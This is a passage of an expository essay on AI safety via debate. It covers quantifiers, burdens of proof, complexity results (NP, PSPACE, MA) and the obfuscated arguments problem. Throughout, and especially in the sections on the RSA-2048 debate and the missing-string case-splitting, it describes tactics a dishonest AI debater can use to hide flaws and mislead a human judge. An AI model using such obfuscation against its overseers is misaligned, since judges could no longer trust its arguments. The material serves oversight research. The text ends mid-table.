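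For a number this small, it would be easier to try dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. With hundreds of digits, trying every possible factor is out of the question, but the certificate stays manageable, since its length grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. It must also include certificates for the larger primes it relies on. A judge who neglects this may accept a sham. Suppose a dishonest debater maintains that 85 is prime and offers the number 4, with 6 and 14 as the "prime factors" of 84. The powers come out right: 4⁸⁴ leaves 1 when divided by 85, while 4¹⁴ and 4⁶ both leave 16. But 6 and 14 are not prime, and 85 is 5 × 17. (Since 2002 computers have also had a polynomial-time test for primes, so a judge with a computer can do without the certificate.)

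Even an infinite domain need not be an obstacle. Suppose a debater claims that some division of a budget meets all of these conditions, where x is the amount for staff and y the amount for equipment, in millions of dollars:

- x + y ≤ 10
- x − y ≥ 4
- y ≥ 4

Adding the second condition to twice the third gives x + y ≥ 12, which contradicts the first, even though any two of the conditions are compatible. Farkas' lemma (1902) guarantees that if a finite list of linear inequalities has no solution, adding suitable multiples of them produces a contradiction like this. The honest debater therefore only has to give the judge the multipliers.

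This guarantee does not extend to whole numbers. No whole number satisfies 2x = 1, but x = ½ does, so no such addition can produce a contradiction. This example still has a short refutation, since 2x is even and 1 is odd, but for long lists of inequalities in whole numbers, nobody knows a method that always yields one.

### Why some false claims may have no short refutation

The assignment, factor and budget questions are all in both NP and coNP, since "yes" and "no" answers both have short proofs. If this were true of every question in NP, NP and coNP would be the same class. Most complexity theorists conjecture that they are different. If so, some false existential claims have no short refutation, even though a witness, if one existed, would be easy to check.

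For example, the claim "Some coloring of this map uses only three colors and gives no two neighbors the same one" is easy to verify from the colored map. It can also be easy to refute. The map of the United States needs a fourth color because of Nevada. Coloring Nevada leaves two colors for the five states around it: California, Oregon, Idaho, Utah and Arizona. These states form a ring in which each borders the next, so the two colors would have to alternate, which is impossible with five states.

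Other maps may need a fourth color but have no short proof that they do. Computational Complexity explains that coloring is one of tens of thousands of equivalent problems. A fast procedure can turn any question in NP into a question about coloring a map, with the same answer. So if every false claim that three colors are enough had a short refutation, every false claim in NP would have one too, and NP would equal coNP.

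The conjecture is about what a debater can count on in every case. It does not imply that any particular false claim is hard to refute, and the claims that come up in debates may be more like the map of the United States than like the hardest maps.

No one has proved that NP and coNP differ, either. If P equals NP, then NP equals coNP, because a fast algorithm that decides whether a witness exists also decides whether none does. A proof that NP and coNP differ would therefore also show that P and NP differ, which remains unproved. But P and NP could differ even if NP and coNP were the same.

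Until recently, arguments about hard claims could also appeal to the exponential-time hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. The hypothesis was that, for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n, at most in proportion to n log log n / √(log n). Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also refuted it, with an algorithm that counts the solutions as well. A count of zero refutes the claim that a solution exists, so false claims of this kind have somewhat shorter refutations than we would expect if the hypothesis were true.

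The result would have no practical effect on a debate. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes anything that fits in a computer's memory. But the result does affect what one can infer. The hypothesis had implied, for instance, that no method of finding k mutual friends among n people is much faster than trying every group of k. Fortnow's October post on Computational Complexity cautions that such consequences may still be true, but they now need other support. The new algorithm also brings no improvement for certain other problems in NP, such as deciding whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a given total.

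### Quantifiers hidden in ordinary words

Debaters rarely say "for every x", but many ordinary sentences contain an implicit quantifier. There is often more than one way to make it explicit, and the right-hand column gives one reasonable version of each sentence.

| Ordinary sentence | With the quantifier written out |
|---|---|
| The update is safe | For every phone on the supported list, installing the update deletes no data |
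| Alaska is the best destination | For every other destination, Alaska is better than it |
| Only the expedited service is fast enough | Every service that is fast enough is the expedited one |
| The server never goes down | At every moment from January to June, the server was running |
| There is no evidence that the drug causes headaches | For every published trial, headaches were no more common with the drug than with the placebo |

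All the rewritten claims are universal, so one counterexample would refute any of them. The vague versions are harder to refute because they don't specify what would count as a counterexample.

The vagueness of "safe" usually helps a debater who claims that a phone update is safe. If the opponent finds a phone that lost its data, the claimant can reply that the phone was old, or that an update is safe as long as such losses are rare. But the vagueness helps the opponent if the judge takes "safe" to mean that no harm is possible, because then even a far-fetched accident will look like a refutation. An honest claimant therefore has reason to specify the phones, the kind of harm and any acceptable failure rate before the opponent replies.

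"Best" is ambiguous if some options are not comparable. Irving and colleagues imagine Alice arguing that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. If she is right, it may be true that no destination is better than Alaska but false that Alaska is better than every other destination. The ambiguity helps Alice because she can recommend Alaska as better than every other destination and then, when Bob brings up Bali, defend only the weaker claim that no destination is better.

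People can easily mistake which cases are counterexamples to an "only" claim. A standard passport that arrives on time refutes "Only the expedited service is fast enough", but an expedited passport that arrives late does not. The sentence also suggests that the expedited service *is* fast enough, which the rewritten claim does not assert. A claimant can use this to get the judge to accept the suggestion without evidence. The opponent can respond by asking the claimant to state the two claims separately.

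The word "never" doesn't specify a time period, so a claimant whose server failed in March can say afterwards that "never" meant since the upgrade in April. A claim that the server will never go down is even harder for an honest opponent to refute, because the counterexample may not have happened yet. The opponent would then have to argue from something already known, such as a fault in the design.

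"There is no evidence that the drug causes headaches" could mean that nobody has looked, that researchers looked and found nothing, or that the drug doesn't cause headaches. This ambiguity helps a debater who can show only that nobody has looked but wants the judge to believe the drug doesn't cause headaches. The opponent may have no counterexample to cite because no trial recorded headaches, so a better reply is to ask which trials would have detected the effect. If there were several large ones, the lack of recorded headaches is some evidence that the drug doesn't cause them, but if there were none, it shows only that the question hasn't been adequately studied.

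### Sentences that tolerate exceptions

Linguists call sentences such as "Birds fly" generics. They have no explicit quantifier, and it is hard to add one without changing the meaning. Penguins do not refute "Birds fly", so it cannot mean that all birds fly. "Most birds fly" is closer, but "most" does not work for generics in general. People accept "Ducks lay eggs", although only adult females do. They reject "Ducks are female", although there are at least as many female ducks as egg-laying ones. "Mosquitoes carry malaria" is acceptable even though the great majority do not. So no fixed proportion of exceptions makes a generic false, and neither one counterexample nor a count of them is sure to refute it.

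In a debate, a generic claim can give its defender an unfair advantage. Suppose a dishonest debater argues that a particular job-training scheme will raise its participants' earnings because "job-training schemes raise earnings". It cites two schemes that did. The honest debater cites one that didn't, and the dishonest debater replies that there are always exceptions. But the scheme in question might be an exception too, so the generic claim alone doesn't show that it will raise earnings. The honest debater would do better to point this out than to look for more failed schemes.

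The opposite error is to treat a true generic claim as universal. "Smoking causes lung cancer" is true, and a man who smoked until he was 95 without getting cancer does not refute it. A dishonest debater can still offer him as a counterexample, and may win if the judge has learned that one counterexample is enough to refute a claim. The honest debater can avoid this by saying that smoking raises the risk of lung cancer. That is a claim about rates, so the judge would have to test it by comparing smokers with nonsmokers.

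## Who has to produce what: quantifiers as moves in a game

In the firm with 20 employees and 20 jobs, refuting "For every job, there is someone qualified" takes 20 lookups, because the judge has to rule out each employee. But if the opponent picks a job and the claimant has to name someone who can do it, the judge only has to look up that person. Logicians have used games like this since the late 1950s to explain what "every" and "some" mean. The games also show which debater has the burden, meaning which one must produce something or lose the point.

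### Who picks the item

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games*, the philosopher C. S. Peirce suggested in 1898 that "every" and "some" differ in who chooses the object. The logician Leon Henkin later used a game of this kind to interpret infinitely long sentences, and the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka extended it to "and", "or" and "not". In Hintikka's game, one player defends a sentence and the other attacks it. Each move removes one logical word, until the players reach a plain statement about named things, such as "Dana is qualified to drive the truck". The defender wins if that statement is true.

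| The defender's claim | The next move |
|---|---|
| Every x has property P | The attacker picks an item, and the defender must defend the claim that this item has P |
| Some x has property P | The defender picks the item, and must defend the claim that it has P |
| A and B | The attacker picks A or B, and the defender must defend it |
| A or B | The defender picks A or B, and must defend it |
| Not A | The players swap roles, so the attacker must now defend A |

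Under the rule for "not", the outcome doesn't depend on how one phrases a claim. If "No input crashes the program" means that every input is harmless, the attacker has to pick an input. If it means "It is not the case that some input crashes the program", the players swap roles, and the original attacker still has to pick an input, now to defend "Some input crashes the program".

A player has a winning strategy if some set of instructions wins the game no matter what the other player does. In Hintikka's game, a sentence is true exactly when its defender has a winning strategy and false exactly when the attacker has one. One player always has a winning strategy because the number of moves is limited. Winning a single game proves much less, since the defender of a true claim can still lose by picking the wrong item.

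### An every-some claim, move by move

Suppose that nobody in the firm is qualified to operate the crane, but Alice maintains that for every job there is someone qualified.

1. Alice's claim begins with "every", so Bob picks a job. He picks the crane.
2. Alice now has to defend "Someone is qualified to operate the crane". This begins with "some", so she picks the person. She names Dana.
3. The judge looks up Dana's entry for the crane and finds that she isn't qualified. Bob wins.

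Alice would have lost with any other name too. Bob's whole strategy is to pick the crane. If the claim were true, Alice's winning strategy would be a list naming a qualified person for each job, and she could answer any pick of Bob's from it.

The players move in the order of the quantifiers. To defend "There is someone who is qualified for every job", Alice has to name the person first, and Bob can then choose a job that this person can't do. In a firm of 20 specialists she would lose this game, but she would win if she were defending "For every job, there is someone who is qualified", because Bob would have to choose the job before she named anyone. So a judge who suspects that a debater has proved only the second claim can ask for the person's name before the opponent picks a job.

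Paul Lorenzen and Kuno Lorenz developed a similar system, in which a proponent states a thesis and an opponent challenges it. The challenges match Hintikka's moves: according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic*, the opponent can challenge an "every" claim by asking about any object, and a "some" claim by asking for an example. But the players don't check statements against facts. The proponent may make a plain statement only if the opponent has already made it, so a winning strategy shows that the thesis holds by its logical form alone. AI debate is closer to Hintikka's game, because a judge checks the last statement against the world.

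Lorenzen's dialogues are still useful here because they separate the meaning of the words from the rules of procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* (2022) gives the example of letting one player make two moves at a time, which would change the game considerably without changing what "every" means. Another rule of procedure settles whether a player may take back an answer. In one version of the dialogues, players may answer each challenge only once. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem this can cause with the thesis "Either not A, or if A then A". The proponent can always win by picking the second half, which is true whatever A is. But a proponent who picks "not A" gets stuck when the opponent asserts A, and can't switch to the second half.

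Irving and colleagues adopt an equally strict rule in the vacation debate. If Alice responded to "Bali" by switching from Alaska to Hawaii, Bob should win, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. They admit this would be unnatural between people trying to learn from each other. But it makes sense in training, where the aim is to reward debaters for giving the best answer at the start.

### From two moves to PSPACE

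Irving and colleagues use the same correspondence between quantifiers and moves to work out which questions a debate could settle. They replace the human judge with a procedure H that takes the question q and the debaters' statements and answers yes or no in polynomial time. The debaters can have any amount of computing power. Each additional statement adds a quantifier.

| Statements | Alice is right if | Complexity class | Example of such a claim |
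|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | P | This number is even |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | Some input crashes the program |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | Some destination is at least as good as every other |
| n | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ …, with n quantifiers | ΣₙP | The first player can force a win within n moves |
| Polynomially many | The same, but longer questions get more quantifiers | PSPACE | The first player can force a win in a turn-limited game of Go |

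In the two-statement case, Alice names a destination, Bob names a better one if he can, and the judge compares the two, so a judge who can only compare destinations in pairs can identify the best of thousands. Claims that begin with "every" belong to a matching series of classes, in which the attacker moves first. The first class in that series is coNP, and the second is Π₂P, which contains claims of the same form as the every-some claim about jobs. All these classes with a fixed number of quantifiers make up the polynomial hierarchy. Nobody has proved that each step up the hierarchy adds new questions, and if P equals NP, the entire hierarchy equals P.

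PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can answer with an amount of memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues prove that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge with which perfect play gives the right answer. The proof takes only a few lines, because complexity theorists already knew how to rewrite any such question as a chain of alternating quantifiers followed by a quick check. Li and colleagues trace the idea of unlimited provers convincing a fast verifier back to a 1981 paper on "alternating" computers. Such debates can't solve problems outside PSPACE, because a computer could work out who wins by exploring one line of argument at a time and remembering only the current line.

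Irving and colleagues don't expect trained systems to solve every problem in PSPACE, but the theorem shows that a judge who can only make quick checks need not limit the method. The only limit could be the debaters' skill.

### Counting primes

A series of quick checks can settle a question about an enormous number of cases. One of the 2018 paper's examples is a debate about how many primes there are up to some limit. Suppose Alice says there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are really six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Bob can't refute her by pointing to any one number, since neither a prime nor a non-prime contradicts a total of seven. Instead, Alice has to split the range into halves and give a count for each, and Bob says which count he disputes. They then repeat this with the disputed half.

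| Disputed range | Alice's count | Alice's counts for the halves | True counts | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8 and 3 in 9–16 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 in 9–12 and 1 in 13–16 | 1 and 1 | 9–12 |
| 9–12 | 2 | 1 in 9–10 and 1 in 11–12 | 0 and 1 | 9–10 |
| 9–10 | 1 | 1 for the number 9 and 0 for the number 10 | 0 and 0 | 9 |

Alice has ended up claiming that 9 is prime, and the judge can see that 9 is 3 × 3. The judge has checked four additions and one number.

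Alice couldn't have avoided detection by splitting the ranges differently. Two true counts add up to a true total, so if her total is false and her counts add up to it, at least one count is false. She can decide which half contains the error, or put errors in both, but Bob can always trace an error down to a single number. If she had told the truth from the start, he would have had nothing to dispute. In terms of quantifiers, Alice claims in each round that there exist two counts that add up to the total and that each is correct, so she chooses the counts and Bob chooses which one to challenge.

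Each round halves the range, so a million numbers take 20 rounds, and all the numbers with up to 100 digits take 333. The same method works for long calculations. Alice gives the result and the state of the calculation halfway through, Bob says which half contains a mistake, and they continue until they disagree about a single step. The method requires each step to have a definite outcome, so it doesn't work for simulations that involve chance.

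The ranges also have to be exact. Alice could say that there are four primes between 1 and 7 and three between 7 and 16. If Bob disputes the first count, she lists 2, 3, 5 and 7, and if he disputes the second, she lists 7, 11 and 13. She can defend either count by itself, but they add up to seven only because both include the number 7. A judge can prevent this by making her say which range includes 7.

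Bob has the harder job, because he has to know which half is wrong. The fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly the square root of the limit in steps. For 100-digit numbers that is about 10⁵⁰ steps, far more than any computer could carry out, but the theorem assumes that Bob can do it.

### What happens to Popper's asymmetry

In all these games, a player who claims that something exists has to name it. This makes a false "some" as easy to refute as a false "every", so a dishonest debater no longer gains an advantage from it. For example, a debater who wrongly says that some input crashes the program has to name the input, and the judge can check the claim by running the program on it once.

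This holds for any finite chain of quantifiers. If a claim is false and the attacker plays perfectly, the defender ends up defending a false statement about particular named things. Even Watkins's example, "Every substance is soluble in some solvent", becomes a game with two moves. Bob picks gold, Alice names aqua regia (a mixture of nitric and hydrochloric acid), and the judge only has to decide whether aqua regia dissolves gold. Lorenz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, similarly concluded that for every proposition there is a dialogue that ends in a win or a loss after finitely many moves, although a definite test of whether someone has proved or refuted the proposition exists only in special cases.

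With unlimited debaters, Popper's asymmetry no longer affects the judge's work, though it still holds in logic. To conclude from one harmless input that no input crashes the program, the judge also has to assume that the debater would have named a crashing input if one existed. This assumption holds for an unlimited debater who wants to win, but it did not hold for the chemists who failed to find hafnium, so their failures did not show that the element didn't exist.

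Philosophers call this kind of inference an argument from ignorance, and textbooks usually list it as a fallacy. Walton (1988), in *Burden of Proof*, argues that it can be reasonable. If the FBI investigates a man thoroughly and finds no evidence that he is a Soviet spy, a commission can tentatively conclude that he isn't one. As with the drug and the headaches, the conclusion depends on how thorough the search was. The 2018 theorem assumes, in effect, a perfect search, which real debaters can't carry out.

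The result also assumes that the judge can settle the final statement and that nobody can fake the evidence for it. Irving and colleagues point out that two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if they never reveal the coin. The items must also be short enough to state, since a judge could not read a witness a billion pages long.

Each debater must also see the other's earlier moves. Take the true claim that for each of the numbers 0 and 1 there is a number equal to it. Bob picks 0 or 1, and Alice wins by picking the same number. But if she has to pick without seeing his choice, neither player has a winning strategy, so the result no longer depends on whether the claim is true. This matters for debate because the 2018 paper also considers versions in which both debaters speak at once.

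The naming rule can also make honest debaters lose. In a firm of 367 people, at least two must share a birthday, because there are only 366 possible dates. A debater who knows the headcount but not the birthdays can prove this but can't name the pair, and so would lose under a strict naming rule. The version of Lorenzen's dialogues that follows intuitionistic logic has the same consequence, because its rules require an example for any claim that something exists. In that version, the proponent has no winning strategy for "If not everything lacks the property, then something has it", which is valid in classical logic. A better rule for debate would let the claimant give either an item or a proof that the judge can check.

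### Producing evidence and persuading the judge

The naming rule makes a debater produce something, but it doesn't settle who has to convince the judge that it is what the debater says it is. Lawyers have separate names for these two tasks, which Prakken and Sartor define in *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*. A party with the burden of production must offer some evidence on an issue or lose it without further argument. A party with the burden of persuasion must convince whoever decides the facts, to the degree the law requires, or lose the issue at the end.

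The burden of production and the burden of persuasion can fall on opposite sides. In a murder trial in Britain, the accused has to produce some evidence of self-defense before the court will consider it. The prosecution then has to convince the court that the killing was not in self-defense. Prakken and Sartor also describe a "tactical" burden, which at any moment lies with whoever would probably lose if the argument stopped there. This burden can pass back and forth many times, whereas a party has to meet the burden of production only once.

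For the crashing program, the debater has to do little more than name an input, because the judge can then be convinced by running the program. For "Someone in this firm would make a good manager", the claimant can quickly name Dana, but the judge has no record to look up, so most of the argument is still to come. The naming rule does narrow that argument to one person. If the judge is still in doubt at the end, the result depends on the default verdict, which is what the rules award when neither side has refuted the other.

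Rewording a question can move the burden of production, but only if it changes the quantifiers. Whether the question is "Does any input crash this program?" or "Is this program free of crashes?", the debater who believes the program can crash has to produce an input that crashes it. If the question is "Is there a proof that this program is free of crashes?", the program's defender has to produce the proof. For much ordinary software, nobody can find either a crash or a proof, so the defender wins under the first two wordings and loses under the third. Whoever writes the questions for a debate therefore decides, perhaps without noticing, which side wins when neither can produce a counterexample or a proof.

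The burden can also depend on whether a condition is part of a rule or an exception to it. In the civil cases that Prakken and Sartor discuss, someone who claims that a contract exists has to show that there was an offer and the other party accepted it. If the other party replies that she was insane at the time, she has to produce the evidence, because insanity is an exception. If the rule instead required "acceptance by a sane person", the claimant would have to produce evidence that the other party was sane. Prakken, Reed and Walton therefore argue in *Dialogues About the Burden of Proof* (2005) that disputes about who has the burden are often really about the exact form of the rule.

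Debaters can exploit this. Compare two ways of defending a phone update:

- The update deletes no data on any supported phone with at least 10% battery.
- The update deletes no data on any supported phone, unless its battery was below 10%.

These claims are logically the same. But suppose Bob presents a phone that lost its data, and nobody recorded how full the battery was. Under the first wording, he doesn't yet have a counterexample, because he hasn't shown that the phone belongs to the domain. Under the second, he seems to have one, and Alice seems to need to show that the battery was low. The judge should decide who has to produce the battery reading before either debater knows what it would show.

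A question can also include a claim that the asker ought to support. In Walton's example, a member of parliament asks why the government has subjected her constituents to "savage and unacceptable" cutbacks. The minister replies that the government is doing its best to retrain people. This may be true, but it doesn't challenge her description, which he could have asked her to justify. Similarly, a debater who asks "Why does the update delete people's photos?" has assumed that it deleted somebody's photos. The opponent should ask whose photos it deleted before offering any explanation.

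### How much the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much work these rules save the judge. It defines a claim's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that a judge has to read to be sure of reaching the right verdict when the honest debater plays perfectly. The count includes bits of the underlying data and of the debaters' statements, but not the parts of the debate that the judge skips.

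Suppose there are a million test results, each a pass or a fail, and Alice claims that the number of fails is even. Changing any single result would make a true claim false, so a judge working alone would have to read all million. In a debate, Alice writes down a running tally, "even" or "odd", after each result. If her claim is false, the tally starts out right and ends up wrong, so it must go wrong at some step. Bob gives the number of that step. The judge then reads:

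- Bob's number, which takes 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million
- Alice's tally before that step, the test result itself and her tally after it, which take one bit each

That makes 23 bits. If the tally stays at "odd" after a failed test, Alice has made a mistake and loses. If the step is correct, Bob loses.

No method would let the judge read fewer than 20 bits. The judge's choice of what to read next can depend only on the bits read so far, so the first bit has one possible position, the second has two, the third has four, and so on. With 19 bits, there are at most 2¹⁹ − 1 = 524,287 positions the judge could ever read. Almost half of the test results would never affect the verdict, even though the truth of the claim depends on each of them. In general, judging a claim that depends on all n items requires reading at least log₂ n bits. Random choices hardly help, since a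 judge who picked positions at random and tolerated being wrong a third of the time would still have to read at least 17.

The method extends to any calculation made up of simple steps with two inputs each. Alice writes out the result of every step, Bob points to a wrong one, and the judge reads about log₂ s + 3 bits, where s is the number of steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a million bits of input would require only around 20 readings, however complex the problem. That is a little too optimistic, since 20 is the minimum and a calculation with a trillion steps would require 43 using their own formula, though that is still very few.

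Some questions in PSPACE may need calculations too long for anyone to write out. For these, the debaters first hold an ordinary debate of the 2018 kind. Alice then writes out each step the judge would take to decide that debate, and Bob points to a mistake in what she wrote. The judge's procedure is short even when the original calculation isn't, so the number of bits the judge reads still grows only in proportion to log n. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove the converse, so the claims a judge can settle by reading so few bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, a version of PSPACE in which the computer also gets a fixed hint for each length of input.

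A person judging a real debate doesn't read single bits, and few disputes come with an agreed calculation that would settle them. Nobody can check whether a study used the right comparison group by reading three bits. So the result is best taken as showing how little of a debate the judge might have to look at, not how long the judge would need to think about it. The judge's light workload also depends on Alice writing out the entire calculation and Bob finding the mistake in it. A computer can easily handle a million tallies, but the theorems allow debates in which finding the mistake would take longer than the age of the universe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and they leave open whether the judge's workload would stay this light without that assumption.

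## Counterexamples that exist but cannot be found

A debater with limited computing power may know that a counterexample exists but be unable to name it. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe a simple case in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (2020), which reports on debates they ran at OpenAI with people in place of AI systems. The question is whether any string of 0s and 1s has a certain property. The honest debater argues that one must. The dishonest debater argues that none does by dividing the strings into cases. Neither knows which string has the property.

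Suppose the strings have 20 digits and exactly one of them crashes a program. The dishonest debater claims that no string beginning with 0 crashes it, and that no string beginning with 1 does either. One of these claims is false, but the honest debater doesn't know which, so it has to pick one at random. The dishonest debater then divides that half by the second digit. They continue until a single string is left, which the judge can test. The honest debater wins only if all 20 guesses were right, and the probability of that is

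- (1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576.

If the debaters repeated this during training, it would take about 727,000 debates to give the honest one an even chance of winning once.

Bob used the same kind of halving to expose Alice's false count of the primes up to 16, but he knew the true count for every range. A debater who has to guess loses after one mistake, because the dishonest debater is then defending a true claim about the remaining strings.

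If the strings had only 20 binary digits, the honest debater could run the program on all million or so of them before the debate and would not have to guess. With 256 digits there are about 10⁷⁷ strings, too many for any computer to try.

The difficulty also depends on how rare the counterexamples are. Halving at random amounts to picking one string at random, so the chance of winning equals the proportion of strings that crash the program. If 5% do, the honest debater can hand the judge 100 random strings, with a 99.4% chance that at least one causes a crash. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras include a debate of this kind in their slides for *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024). One debater claims to have an algorithm that reverses Bitcoin's hash function, which is meant to be easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The other debater supplies a file of inputs and predicts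 that the algorithm will fail on at least one of them or take more than an hour. The judge runs the code, it doesn't work, and the second debater wins without having said which input would cause the failure.

The naming rule can hurt the honest debater when counterexamples are rare. It stops a dishonest debater from inventing a crash, but in the missing-string debate the existential claim is true and the honest debater can't name the string. Accepting a proof instead, as with the shared birthday, helps only if the judge can tell that the proof is sound.

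### The factors of RSA-2048

*Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) shows how this can go wrong, using the example of a debate about whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, has any prime factors smaller than itself. The number is the product of two large primes, which nobody had found at the time.

A computer can quickly show that a number is composite, meaning that it has such factors, without finding any of them. If N is a prime greater than 2, then 2^(N−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N, so any other remainder shows that N is composite. For example, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, so 91 is composite, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13. In the debate about RSA-2048, the honest debater reports the result of a primality test and proves that the test is always right when it identifies a number as composite.

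The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. It chooses X so that the two claims look equally plausible. For simplicity, both claims cover only factors up to the square root of RSA-2048. Only the smaller of its two primes is in that range, so exactly one of the claims is false.

The honest debater knows that one of the claims is false but not which one. If it could always tell, it could find the factor by dividing the range about a thousand times and following the false claim each time. RSA encryption is secure only if nobody can factor such numbers.

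The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest argument, saying that the proof about the primality test must contain a mistake, though it doesn't know where. Checking a few steps hardly helps the judge decide which complaint is right, because every step of the honest argument is correct and so is almost every step of the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular example would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that checking the proof about the test is far easier than factoring the number. If nobody can find a mistake in the proof, there probably isn't one, whereas failing to find a factor is only weak evidence that none exists. A patient judge with a computer could even check the whole honest argument.

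They expect more realistic arguments to be harder to tell apart, and point out that mathematicians have believed some incorrect proofs for years. In 1879, for instance, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colors are enough for any map. The conclusion was right, but the proof had a flaw, which Percy Heawood found eleven years later.

### Long arguments as universal claims

Anyone who relies on an argument with n steps is also making a universal claim about it:

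- ∀i ≤ n: step i is sound (every step is sound).

One unsound step is a counterexample to the claim that all n steps of an argument are sound. The judge may be able to check that step in a minute, but a debater may have to go through all n steps to find it.

Barnes and Christiano call this difficulty the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater presents an argument too large to search, in which a few flawed steps lead to a false conclusion. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows where the flaws are. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being flawed.

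The judge can't reject arguments just for being large, because honest ones can be just as large. Checking random steps doesn't help much either. Suppose an argument has a million steps, and the judge thinks it equally likely that all of them are sound or that exactly one isn't. If the judge checks 100 steps at random and finds nothing wrong, the probability of a flaw should fall only from 50% to 49.9975%.

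Barnes ran into a smaller version of the problem while playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water further. She believed that without friction the pipes had to squirt equally far, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side appealed to Bernoulli's principle, which says that the pressure in a fluid is lower where it flows faster. This seemed to imply a higher pressure in one pipe, and so a longer jet. She was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't find the flaw. A judge might still have preferred the perpetual motion argument because it was simpler. But the researchers wanted debates to come down to one small claim, so that judges would not have to weigh two large arguments against each other.

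An expert's own reasons may not help locate the flaw either. Barnes and Christiano note that experts often trust a way of approaching a problem because it has worked on many others, and a layperson can't check that experience step by step. The honest debater then has to build a separate argument for the judge, which may be much longer than the reasoning that convinced the debater. When they had written out less than half of each of two honest arguments about physics questions, each already contained around 30 claims. They add that the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a claim to favor the honest side, which is probably too much to ask. Even that might not be enough, because if a conclusion depends on 60 independent claims and the judge is 99% sure of each, the judge should be only 55% sure that all of them are true.

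A reader of the post suggested holding a second debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated in this way. That could work for RSA-2048, where the honest debater can explain why the factor is hard to find. It would help Barnes less in the debate about the pipes, because she would have to convince the judge that she could easily miss a flaw.

Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate could establish any conclusion supported by an argument that people can follow one step at a time, however long the argument. They now consider this too optimistic. They write that if the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of work, judges can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, which most complexity theorists think is much smaller than PSPACE. MA resembles NP, except that the checker may make random choices and occasionally be wrong. A true claim in MA has a short proof that the checker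 accepts with probability above 2/3, while the checker accepts any supposed proof of a false claim with probability below 1/3. A single AI could also write out such a proof, so when debaters are limited, a second debater may not extend the range of questions a judge can settle, although it can still save the judge from reading the entire proof.

### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed their 2024 protocols to allow this kind of saving. They call a debate doubly efficient if both the judge and the honest debater can work quickly. The honest debater must be able to win in polynomial time, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power.

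In the simplest version, as in the running tally of failed tests, Alice writes out a whole calculation and Bob points to a step he disputes. If the calculation has T steps, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T, which is not much more than solving the problem without a debate. Checking the disputed step takes the same number of human judgments however long the calculation is.

Bob can always find a mistake, because he can repeat the calculation and compare it with Alice's. This defeats the case-splitting argument about the missing string. If Alice claims that no 20-digit string crashes the program, she has to list the result for each of the 1,048,576 strings, and Bob can check the list until he finds the false entry. With 256 digits she can't write the list, so she can't use the argument.

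An honest debater who says that some 256-digit string crashes the program needs a witness, such as the string itself. The protocols cover questions that a polynomial-time calculation can answer, and also questions in NP and MA if the honest debater already has a witness. If the question is whether a proof of some manageable length exists, the proof can be the witness. The protocols don't help a debater find the string or the proof.

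Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allow for questions on which people disagree. They imagine AI debaters reviewing the research on whether caffeine improves learning in college students, with instructions to exclude studies that have clear methodological flaws. Suppose one debater, Alice, excludes a study and estimates a probability of 3/4 that a human rater would see such a flaw in it. The other debater, Bob, can stop the debate there, and the judge then asks human raters. Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 3/4, and otherwise Bob wins.

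The number of human judgments needed grows in proportion to K², where K limits how much small errors in these probabilities can change the final result. An average of many people's answers has a low K, because small errors barely change it. Whether the number of "yes" answers is odd can have a very high K, because changing any one answer reverses the result. Even for K = 1, the formula in the published protocol gives about 20 million judgments, because the raters' share has to match Alice's estimate to within 1/600. A standard statistical bound suggests that about a million would achieve that precision. The number of judgments can therefore be far more than a developer could afford, even when it doesn't depend on the length of the calculation.

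The guarantees also assume that the debaters can predict human judgments accurately and that somebody could, in principle, check the whole written argument. They don't extend to conclusions whose only known arguments are too long to write out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases a dishonest debater could quickly produce an argument that would take the honest one exponential time to refute. They leave open whether another version of debate could handle some of these cases. Prover-estimator debate is a later attempt to do so, while *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies what a judge can verify with a single AI and no opponent.

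### Three refutations of 2026

In 2026 AI systems refuted three well-known mathematical conjectures that experts had been unable to settle for decades. Some of the refutations took much more work to check than others.

| Conjecture | Dates from | What refuted it | What someone has to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian conjecture | 1939 | One formula | One determinant and the values at three points |
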